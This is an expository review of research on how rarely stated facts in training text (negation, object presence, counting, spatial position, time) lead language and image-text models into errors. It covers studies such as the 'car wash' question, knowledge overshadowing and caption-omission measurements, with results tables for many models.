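The models usually ranked typical events above impossible ones, as in the earlier research. But when the choice was between endings like "guest" and "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. A smaller test in Mandarin produced the same pattern. Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. On most comparisons, the models improved with training, and the largest scored best at the end. On the "guest" and "medication" comparison, no model rose above chance at any stage, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

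Reporting bias probably doesn't explain this failure, since people seldom write either sentence. Michaelov and colleagues propose that models rely partly on how closely a word relates to the topic. This usually helps predict text, because a passage about curing a disease is more likely to mention medication than guests. The result doesn't mean that an assistant would say a medication had discovered a cure, because the study tested base models. Michaelov and colleagues chose them to study how world knowledge affects predictions, not how well models answer questions.

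### What lions don't do

People seldom write that lions don't live in the ocean. Negation itself is common, and *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found it in 23% to 30% of sentences in general text. But there are countless places where lions don't live, and hardly any are worth mentioning. Picture captions have a similar gap, because they rarely mention what a picture doesn't show.

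Chen and colleagues tested models on 4,000 simple claims about everyday things, half true and half false, from the ConceptNet database. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as "do lions live in the ocean?", and wrote factual sentences from keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean". For a false claim, the sentence had to include a negation. Both tasks tested the models' written answers, not their probabilities for fixed sentences. The table shows the share of false claims that each model handled correctly after seeing ten solved examples.

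| Model | Yes-or-no question | Written sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 80.8% | 28.2% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 84.7% | 61.4% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 79.5% | 73.6% |
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 78.4% |

For true claims, the same models wrote correct sentences 89% to 98% of the time. After correctly answering "no" to a direct question about a false claim, they often wrote a sentence that stated the claim as true.

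One cause of these errors seems to be that some words often appear together. The three models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely did worst on false claims whose words most often occur in the same sentence. For example, worms and birds are often mentioned together, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. When a claim was true, the task was easier if its words often occurred together.

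Chen and colleagues also blame a reporting bias against negative statements. They show that InstructGPT more often wrote correct negative sentences about false claims when its prompt contained 15 negative examples instead of five, alongside the same number of positive examples (five). Its sentences about true claims did not get worse. This evidence is weak because examples also show a model what kind of sentence the user wants, so they could have the same effect whatever caused the original errors.

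In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the keywords with a question but still asked for a full sentence. InstructGPT did almost as well as it had on the yes-or-no task. They suggest this is because training text contains many negative statements that follow questions, such as "No, lions do not live in the ocean." When the prompt included no examples, about 85% of the sentences InstructGPT wrote in reply to questions began with "yes" or "no". This fits the idea that models produce negative facts most reliably in the kinds of passages where people write them.

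InstructGPT also scored higher on false claims when it reasoned before writing a sentence. Its score rose from 61.4% to 70.7% when it first wrote a short deduction, and to 69.2% when it first stated a related fact, such as "lions live on land". Both methods slightly lowered its score on true claims.

Rezaei and Reformat (2023) found in *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models* that unusual questions containing negation could also mislead GPT-3. By early 2023, the gap between the two tasks had narrowed to about seven percentage points for ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback helped, because people often correct a model or tell it what not to do. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since released far more capable models.

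### From agreement to cause

The colour studies provide the most direct evidence linking errors to biased text. Paik and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on objects whose text counts were further from human ratings. This correlation is more convincing than a low average score, but the inaccurate counts and the models' errors could have a common cause. For example, if people rarely write about an object, its text counts will be unreliable and a model will have little to learn from.

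Failures on a probe are also hard to interpret. A different prompt greatly improved BERT's score on shapes and PaLM's on colours, without any change to either model. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that good results on a well-designed test are much more reliable than bad ones, although it lists negation among the areas where models of the time seemed systematically weak.

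A correct answer can also have several explanations. A model may answer that bananas are yellow because it combined indirect clues or because its training text stated the fact. Kamath and colleagues note that researchers have built large collections of common-sense facts to supply what ordinary text leaves out. Publishing a test such as CoDa also puts seldom-stated facts on the web, where developers may collect them for later models.

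Probes also need an answer key, but people don't always agree about what is obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found that people agreed only moderately about how far statements count as common sense, with an average correlation of 0.60. A low correlation between a model and human ratings may therefore partly reflect disagreement among the raters.

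To test whether missing text causes an error, researchers would need to train two models on corpora that differ only in how often they mention, say, yellow bananas, and then give both the same probe. The colour and event studies mostly tested already trained models, and Liu and colleagues could not compare PaLM's answers with counts from its training text.

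## Tests of current models on questions whose deciding fact goes unsaid

Most probes test whether a model has learned a fact that people seldom state, but a question that spread online in February 2026 tests whether a model applies such a fact. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon user who put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking.

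People have little reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. A review might mention the price or the queue, but readers already assume the car was there. Advice to walk short distances instead of driving is presumably much more common, since people write about exercise and fuel. A model could therefore learn a strong link between short distances and walking, but only a weak one between washing a car and bringing it along.

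### Results on the original question

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich ran the question for Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models. Each model had to choose between walking and driving and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 of the 53 chose driving, the right answer. Over ten further tries, five models were right every time, 15 were right some of the time and 33 were never right. The wrong answers typically pointed out that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. Two of the right answers on the first try, both from Perplexity models, ignored the need to bring the car. They argued that walking burns calories and that producing the extra food would pollute more than the drive.

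Of 10,000 people given the same choice, only 71.5% chose to drive. The others surely know that washing a car requires the car, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a person or a model lacks the knowledge. The wording may also mislead, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive normally implies that both would work.

The question has also become less useful as a test, and researchers need new ones, because a model that now answers correctly may have been trained on the answer. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky said that models had since learned the answer because people discussed it online. However, in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking. One was GLM-5, which had chosen driving in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs.

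### How distance competes with the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven models preferred walking as the distance changed. They used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive").

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, and 13.8 means about a million to one.

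The main test had six versions of the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Li and colleagues added six questions about filling a car's tank and six about replacing a flat tyre. Six of the seven models together gave 9 correct answers out of 108. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. The answers counted as correct for the tyre questions are debatable, because driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel. Without the tyre questions, the six models' combined score falls to 3 out of 72.

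Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance.

| Model | Car wash score at 100 m | Average effect of needing the car | Prefers driving to car wash from | Prefers driving to coffee shop from |
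|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

In every model, the score for the car wash fell with distance much as the score for the coffee shop did. The need for the car lowered the whole curve, so the models took it into account, but in six of them the preference for walking short distances was stronger. GPT-OSS-20B still preferred walking when the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

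GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, and not because it gave the need for the car unusual weight. That need lowered its score by 2.5, about as much as in some of the models that failed.

These scores describe a model's immediate answer. Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so the models had no chance to reason in writing first.

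### Other hidden conditions and newer models

GPT-OSS-120B was less successful on a broader test by Li and colleagues, who gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with an unstated condition and let them answer freely. It came last, with 70.6% correct. Models did worst when the condition was that some object had to be present, such as the car at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on those questions and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds, which included questions about closed shops and loads too heavy to carry.

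Reporting bias could explain this difference. Shops publish their opening hours and manufacturers publish weight limits, but people don't post signs telling drivers to bring the car. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the kinds of question differ in other ways. For example, questions in which a short distance suggested the wrong answer were also harder than those with other misleading cues.

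A correct answer can also come from a habit of choosing the more cautious option. To check for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry, which reverses the right answer. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on each answer. In July 2026 they tested ten models:

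| Model | Correct when the condition applied | Wrong when it did not apply | Correct when an object had to be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 48% |
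| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | – |

Only 16 of the pairs required an object to be present, so the last column is approximate. Several models almost never missed such conditions, while others still missed about half. All ten made more errors of the opposite kind, acting on a condition that did not apply. Those errors cannot come from overlooking the condition, and detecting them requires the second question in each pair.

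*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. Its 1,145 requests contain something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these rates do not indicate how often models fail in everyday use. Developers have since released stronger models, which none of these studies tested.

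### When a common association overrides a rarer one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe how a model can combine true statements into a false one. If a question contains several conditions, one that is common in the training text can overshadow a rarer one. They found that errors became more frequent as the imbalance between the two grew and as the description of the common condition got longer.

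*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines overshadowing using two groups of true statements. Each statement contains some words shared by both groups, some words specific to its own group, and an answer. For example, 1,000 recipes might give ten minutes for a hard-boiled egg, while ten recipes for high altitude give a longer time. Overshadowing occurs if a question mentions high altitude and the model still answers "ten minutes". *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) calls the common knowledge "dominant" and the rarer knowledge "subordinate".

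Here the corpus does contain the rarer fact, so overshadowing differs from a complete omission. Reporting bias could still produce the imbalance.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical model of this competition. A prompt contains cues, such as "50 metres" and "car wash", and each cue suggests a task, such as choosing transport by distance or getting the car to where it needs to be. Their main theorem compares a shortcut, which leads to the wrong answer, with the association that leads to the right one. In simplified form,

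P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (*f*_shortcut / *f*_correct) × (*c*_shortcut / *c*_correct).

Here *f* is how often each combination of cue and task appeared in pretraining, and *c* is the probability that following the cue produces its answer. The symbol ≳ means "greater than or approximately equal to". If the shortcut was more frequent and leads to its answer at least as reliably, the model will favour the wrong answer.

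The theorem assumes that only these two associations matter and that they lead to different answers. It also assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between them, so past frequency determines the answer almost by default. Hu and colleagues also give a version that relaxes this last assumption. If the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each association by a factor of at most *B*, the shortcut still determines the answer when it is more than *B*² times as frequent as the other association. A prompt that could change each weight tenfold might therefore fail to overcome a shortcut that was over 100 times as common. These results apply only if models work this way, which has to be tested empirically.

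### Known facts that models fail to use

Hu and colleagues tested their account with a benchmark called TrapQA. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten.

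Hu and colleagues also asked, in separate conversations, whether each scientist had won the prize. This let them identify errors a model made even though it answered correctly about both scientists when asked directly. They tested each model without web search, with less and with more reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Share of errors where the model answered both direct questions correctly |
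|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | less | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | more | 3.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | less | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | more | 10.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | less | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | more | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | less | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | more | 10.6% | 45% |

The last column probably overstates the models' knowledge, because random guesses on two yes-or-no questions would both be right a quarter of the time. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate. Still, missing knowledge alone is unlikely to explain so many errors. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight versions made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare two people when the prompt supplied the facts, but they often failed to recall the deciding fact while reading the description.

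The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, a mechanic is waiting to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, and the user asks whether to drive the mower there or walk without it. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Unlike the car wash question, these prompts include the deciding requirement, but the model still has to work out which answer follows from it.

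### The link to omission

None of these studies counted how often training text states that a car must be at the car wash, or how often it recommends walking short distances. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure these frequencies in the commercial models' training text. Their results and the distance curves are evidence that models rely too much on prominent cues, but they do not show that reporting bias made those cues so strong.

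Hu and colleagues found that errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, in all eight versions. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. They measured fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its number of readers and its external links. The result counts against a simple version of the frequency explanation, in which models favour whatever appears most often in their training text. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular award. Famous people may also be easier to rule out because models can retrieve more facts about them.

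Post-training might also contribute. If human reviewers reward advice that is healthy and saves fuel, a model could learn to recommend walking regardless of what its pretraining corpus contained. Researchers could test this by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it.

### Prompts that bring out the condition

The strongest evidence that models have the missing knowledge is that a change of prompt can make them use it. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. Without further instructions, it recommended walking every time. When Jo told it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended driving 17 times, although these instructions contained no facts about cars. The model had described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers,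 and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

Supplying relevant facts helped less. When Jo told the model that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, but did not ask it to state the task, it chose driving 6 times out of 20. Jo also followed up each of the 20 wrong answers given without instructions by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 19 times. That question is a strong hint, but the model still had to supply the answer. Jo tested only one model on one question, so the size of these effects may not generalise.

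Li and colleagues found similar evidence across more questions. Adding a clause that stated the deciding condition raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. The models could apply the condition when the question stated it, but often missed it otherwise.

Wu and colleagues took cases in which four models had noticed that a request was impossible but helped with it anyway. Each model got over 90% of these cases right when asked about the impossibility outside the original task. The models had already shown some awareness of the problem in these cases, so the result does not establish what they knew in cases where they never mentioned it.

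Whether a model reasons before it answers also matters. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same step-by-step instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose driving 100 times out of 100. Jo did not test that model without the instructions, so it might have done well anyway. But when the instructions were part of a long prompt for an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to "lead with specifics", it chose driving 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. In a separate trial, the model began its response with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

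This may partly explain why similar prompts did little in the test with matched pairs. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and measured whether each model got better at telling when a condition applied. The only clear improvement among the 12 combinations was a gain of four percentage points for DeepSeek R1 when it first broke the goal into steps. GPT-5.4 had missed about half of the conditions that required an object to be present, and none of the prompts raised its overall accuracy on questions with a condition by as much as one percentage point. Li and colleagues asked for the answer on the first line, so any reasoning a model wrote in its response came too late to affect its choice.

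## Image captions: a test that runs from omission to error to repair

Kamath and colleagues measured how often training text omits the deciding fact, which none of the car wash studies did. They studied image-text models (also called vision-language models), which learn from images paired with text. They estimated how often captions include four kinds of content, tested models on the same four kinds, and then tried to get people to write down the missing content.

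### What people leave out of captions

A person posting a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Kamath and colleagues expected captions to lack four things, for different reasons:

- *Position.* "A cat left of a dog" gives one animal more importance for no reason, and readers can't tell whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. Most people would write "a cat and a dog".
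- *Number.* Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers care about the difference.
- *Negation.* Someone looking at a picture of a cat and a dog has no reason to write that it contains no parrots.
- *Time.* What happens next is usually either too obvious to mention or unknown to the writer.

Grice's maxim of quantity explains much of this, but caption writers also have no particular question to answer. They are describing a picture for strangers, whereas people in conversation usually know what their listener wants to find out.

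To test these expectations, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of training text for keywords. They searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, "before" and "after" for time, two to ten (in words or digits) for number, and "not" and "n't" for negation. Many matches had nothing to do with the picture, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers examined 100 matches for each kind of content in each collection and scaled down the totals accordingly. In LAION-2B, a collection of web images with their captions, 8.8% of captions contained a number. Only about a fifth of those examined used it to count something visible, so the researchers estimated that 1.7% of all captions did.

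| Training text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (mixed sources) | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo (mixed sources) | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

These estimates are rough. With only 100 matches examined, the true figure for numbers in LAION-2B could be from about 1% to 2.5%, and the search missed other wordings, such as "behind" or "without". For negation, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 0.70% of the 414 million captions in a smaller LAION collection, close to the 0.8% that Kamath and colleagues had found before checking by hand. Park and colleagues also noticed that the negation was often unrelated to the image. In one caption for a picture of ribs, it was part of a promise that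 cooks would not fail with the recipe.

### How models score on the missing content

Kamath and colleagues tested two types of model. OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of OpenAI's CLIP, turn an image and a text into lists of numbers and score how well the two match. Generative models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo take an image and a question and write an answer. The four tests, adapted from existing ones, were as follows:

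- *Position*: 412 photos of two household objects, each with four captions that differ only in whether one object is on, under, left of or right of the other.
- *Number*: 507 images containing between two and ten of some object.
- *Negation*: 800 images, each with four captions stating that an object is not something, such as "not red". Only one caption is true.
- *Time*: 200 images, each with one caption placing it before an event and one placing it after.

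The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
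| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The OpenCLIP models did worse than chance on negation because they ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions negate something visible in the image, so a model that ignores "not" and matches "red" to a red car will choose a false caption. The models' negation scores were close to 100 minus their scores for recognising the same attributes. Their counting scores may overstate their ability, because the test images came from LAION, the source of their training data.

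Kamath and colleagues argue that models do worst on the content their training text most often omits. OpenCLIP fits this pattern, since its clearest success was counting, and numbers are the most common of the four kinds of content in LAION. Comparisons between models fit less well. By the estimates above, LLaVA-1.5's training text has about twice Molmo's share of content about position and time, yet Molmo scored higher on both. Molmo also trained on coordinates of objects in images, which a keyword search can't count, and this could explain its score on position. For time, the shares are 0.6% and 0.3%, and the difference may be too small for these rough estimates to establish.

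### Whether scale can help

To find out whether larger models or more data would solve the problem, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models. The models varied in size and had been trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion captioned images. Errors fell steeply on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, as the computing used in training increased. They did not fall on position or time, and the error rate on negation stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but the fitted curve implies that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

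Kamath and colleagues also tested an OpenCLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored lower than the ordinary version on position, counting and time. The largest drop was on counting, from 43.4% to 23.3%, which may partly reflect the ordinary model's exposure to LAION images. On negation the model scored higher, 15.5% against 11.5%, but still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this kind of information. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and did not report a count of keywords in the translated captions.

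This evidence does not fully support the claim that scale cannot overcome reporting bias. All 32 models share one basic design, and the conclusion about matching people depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. Kamath and colleagues accept that such trends might not hold at much larger scales. When the generative model LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its score on position rose from 37.6% to 61.7%, though its scores on number and time hardly changed and its score on negation fell.

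Closed models such as o1 scored far higher on most of the tests, but their developers do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of better data. Qwen2-VL has only 7 billion parameters and scored 98.3% on position, which suggests that size is not essential, but its developers have not fully disclosed its training data either.

Colour is the most obvious counterexample, because Liu and colleagues found that large text-only models usually get objects' typical colours right despite biased text. Kamath and colleagues excluded colour because a colour looks much the same on different objects, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

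This argument works for models that process images, but it can't explain the success of text-only models, which must have learned about colours from other things people write. Scale may therefore help when the missing fact can be worked out from other text. The argument also fits some of the four kinds of content better than others. Three dogs and three cups have something in common that a model could learn, and the OpenCLIP models improved most clearly with scale on counting.

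### Asking people for what they omit

If people omit this content by choice, different instructions should bring it out. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having paid workers caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. Three sets were close to those used for existing collections, including PixMo, part of Molmo's training data. The researchers wrote the fourth set to ask for all four kinds of content. Captions had to be at least eight words long. The researchers then counted by hand the captions that contained each kind of content.

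| Content of captions | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Researchers' own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

The images were the same, so the instructions probably caused the large differences. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions, and writers supplied more of both but still hardly ever mentioned time. The original COCO instructions told writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, which may partly explain why those captions lack temporal content.

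Asking for longer captions did not have the same effect. When the researchers required at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, people gave more of the details they already tended to give. Of 50 captions, 10 mentioned position and 25 included a count, about double the earlier rates, but none contained negation or anything about time.

This experiment is good evidence that reporting bias produces the gaps, but it does not test whether filling them improves a model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training corpus under their instructions, so they ran a smaller test of counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in captions written under their instructions. The model's score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples, of which 6.9%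 involved counting.

The extra counting examples added 3.7 percentage points, or about 19 of the 507 test images, and left the model far below human performance. The examples came from TallyQA, an existing collection of counting questions, not from the new captions, so some of the gain could come from practice at answering such questions.

### Captions written by models

Developers could save money by having a language model write the captions instead of people, but the model itself learned from people's writing. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to mention the number and relative position of objects. This text contained more relevant keywords than COCO, but Kamath and colleagues found that many of the statements were wrong, such as "left of" where the object was on the right. After the hand checks, they estimated the share of genuine counting at 6.0%, compared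 with 10.4% in COCO. Negation and time remained rare, as they do when people write without being asked to include them.

More careful methods check the generated text against the image. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had a language model suggest objects that would fit a scene but were not mentioned in its caption. An object detector confirmed the objects were absent from the image, and the language model then wrote captions mentioning their absence. The table shows how further training on different captions changed CLIP's score on a test with four possible descriptions of each image.

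| Further training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 34.7% |
| Captions with added negation | 47.3% |
| Added negation, plus practice at choosing among captions | 54.4% |

This is stronger evidence for repair than the LLaVA counting test, because the original captions lowered the score while captions with negation for the same image collection raised it. But the last version also changed the training task to one that resembled the test. Park and colleagues had similar success with only 229,000 generated captions. Their version of CLIP improved from 71.0% to 80.2% at choosing between a caption saying an object was present and one saying it was absent.

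In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains when they used another image-text model to judge search results. CLIP's first result was suitable for 40.3% of searches containing negation, which rose to 43.8% after further training on the captions from Alhamoud and colleagues.

### Training methods and model design

Omissions in captions may matter less than how a model learns from the captions. CLIP learns by matching each image to its caption among many others in a batch. A batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so "dog" and "grass" are usually enough to find the match. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this lets a model ignore position or negation even when a caption mentions it. The omissions and the training method therefore reinforce each other.

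Sammani and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder already represents negation. A simple classifier could use the numbers inside the encoder to tell original captions from negated ones at least 99% of the time. The classifier may only have detected words such as "not", so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that CLIP understands negation. But when the researchers shifted those numbers in the direction associated with negation, the share of searches with a suitable first result rose from 44.9% to 54.3% on a simpler set of searches. Retraining CLIP on the captions from Alhamoud and colleagues gave 53.1%. The shift required 4,000 captions and their negated versions but no new training of CLIP.

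Some of CLIP's limits may come from its design. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model of this type cannot correctly represent the basic content of images and also correctly handle position or negation. CLIP represents each image and each text as a single point and measures the angle between them. For an image of two objects to match the names of both, its point must be essentially a combination of the points for the separate objects. Adding the points for a cat and a dog gives the same result in either order, so the combination doesn't record which animal is on the left. The proof depends on the paper's conditions for an ideal model, and it doesn't cover generative models, although many of those use CLIP to process images.

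Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, tested versions of LLaVA with different image encoders and ways of recording where each part of an image is. These changes affected how well the models handled position but did not fully solve the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports better spatial reasoning after changing how a model handles the numbers that represent an image, without changing the original training data.

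In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) deliberately left a gap in a small model's counting data. They trained it to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in images of a Go board. The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones and got every larger number wrong. A simple classifier could still recover the correct number from the model's internal representation of the image. The model could also judge with over 70% accuracy whether an image of 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters, although it did worse on the larger numbers.

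Pang and colleagues blame the model's design, because the model had learned the number words and could detect the stones but failed to connect them. Their experiment also supports the view that missing training examples contributed to the errors, which began exactly where the paired examples stopped. A better design would let the model generalise from fewer examples, while filling the gap in the corpus would reduce how much it had to generalise.

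### Newer results on negation and counting

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 generative models on negated two-choice questions, such as "Who did not write this book?" The best model scored 72.7%, compared with 92.2% on the original questions. In some model families, accuracy on the negated questions fell and then rose as the models grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are better than small ones at answering the original question but still overlook "not", so they choose the wrong answer more often. Testing only smaller models could therefore miss a later improvement.

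Recent models still have difficulty with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measured how often models changed their answer after a question was negated. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 61.4% and 57.1% of the time on two sets of questions about images. Size helped within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate on the first set rose from 46.3% for the smallest model tested to 77.5% for the largest.

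Counting has improved more clearly. In *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), many recent models scored above 85% on simple counting questions, and the largest Qwen3.5 model reached 92.9%. Reasoning before answering raised the Qwen3.5 models' overall scores by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on photos of two to ten objects, and the models scored from 58.9% to 92.2%. On images of dots, the two strongest models stayed at about 80% accuracy or better up to 150 dots, while the weakest did so only up to three. Counting is thus no longer a general weakness, though crowded photos remain hard. On photos of 8 to 80 objects, no model answered more than 52% correctly when asked for just a number.

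Some remaining errors come from what models have learned about familiar objects, not from a lack of counting examples. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on altered images, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. The models had answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but averaged 17% correct on the altered ones. Of all their answers, 75.7% matched what would normally be true. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in the tests by Deng and colleagues, answering 73.6% correctly on similar images.

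The same model was right 55.2% of the time when asked to count objects that were not in the image, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 96.4%. Captions seldom mention absent objects, but that omission alone can't explain why the smaller model did so much better. Deng and colleagues suspect that training models to find and describe details has made some of them prone to reporting things that aren't there.

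## Correlational studies: how often a fact is written and how well it is recalled

If gaps in training text cause errors, a model should recall a fact better when its training text states that fact more often. Researchers test this by counting the training documents that state a fact, or at least mention its subject, and comparing the counts with the model's accuracy on questions about that fact.

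In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) applied this design to whole training corpora. For a question about the city where Dante was born, their program counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of the open model BLOOM answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did.

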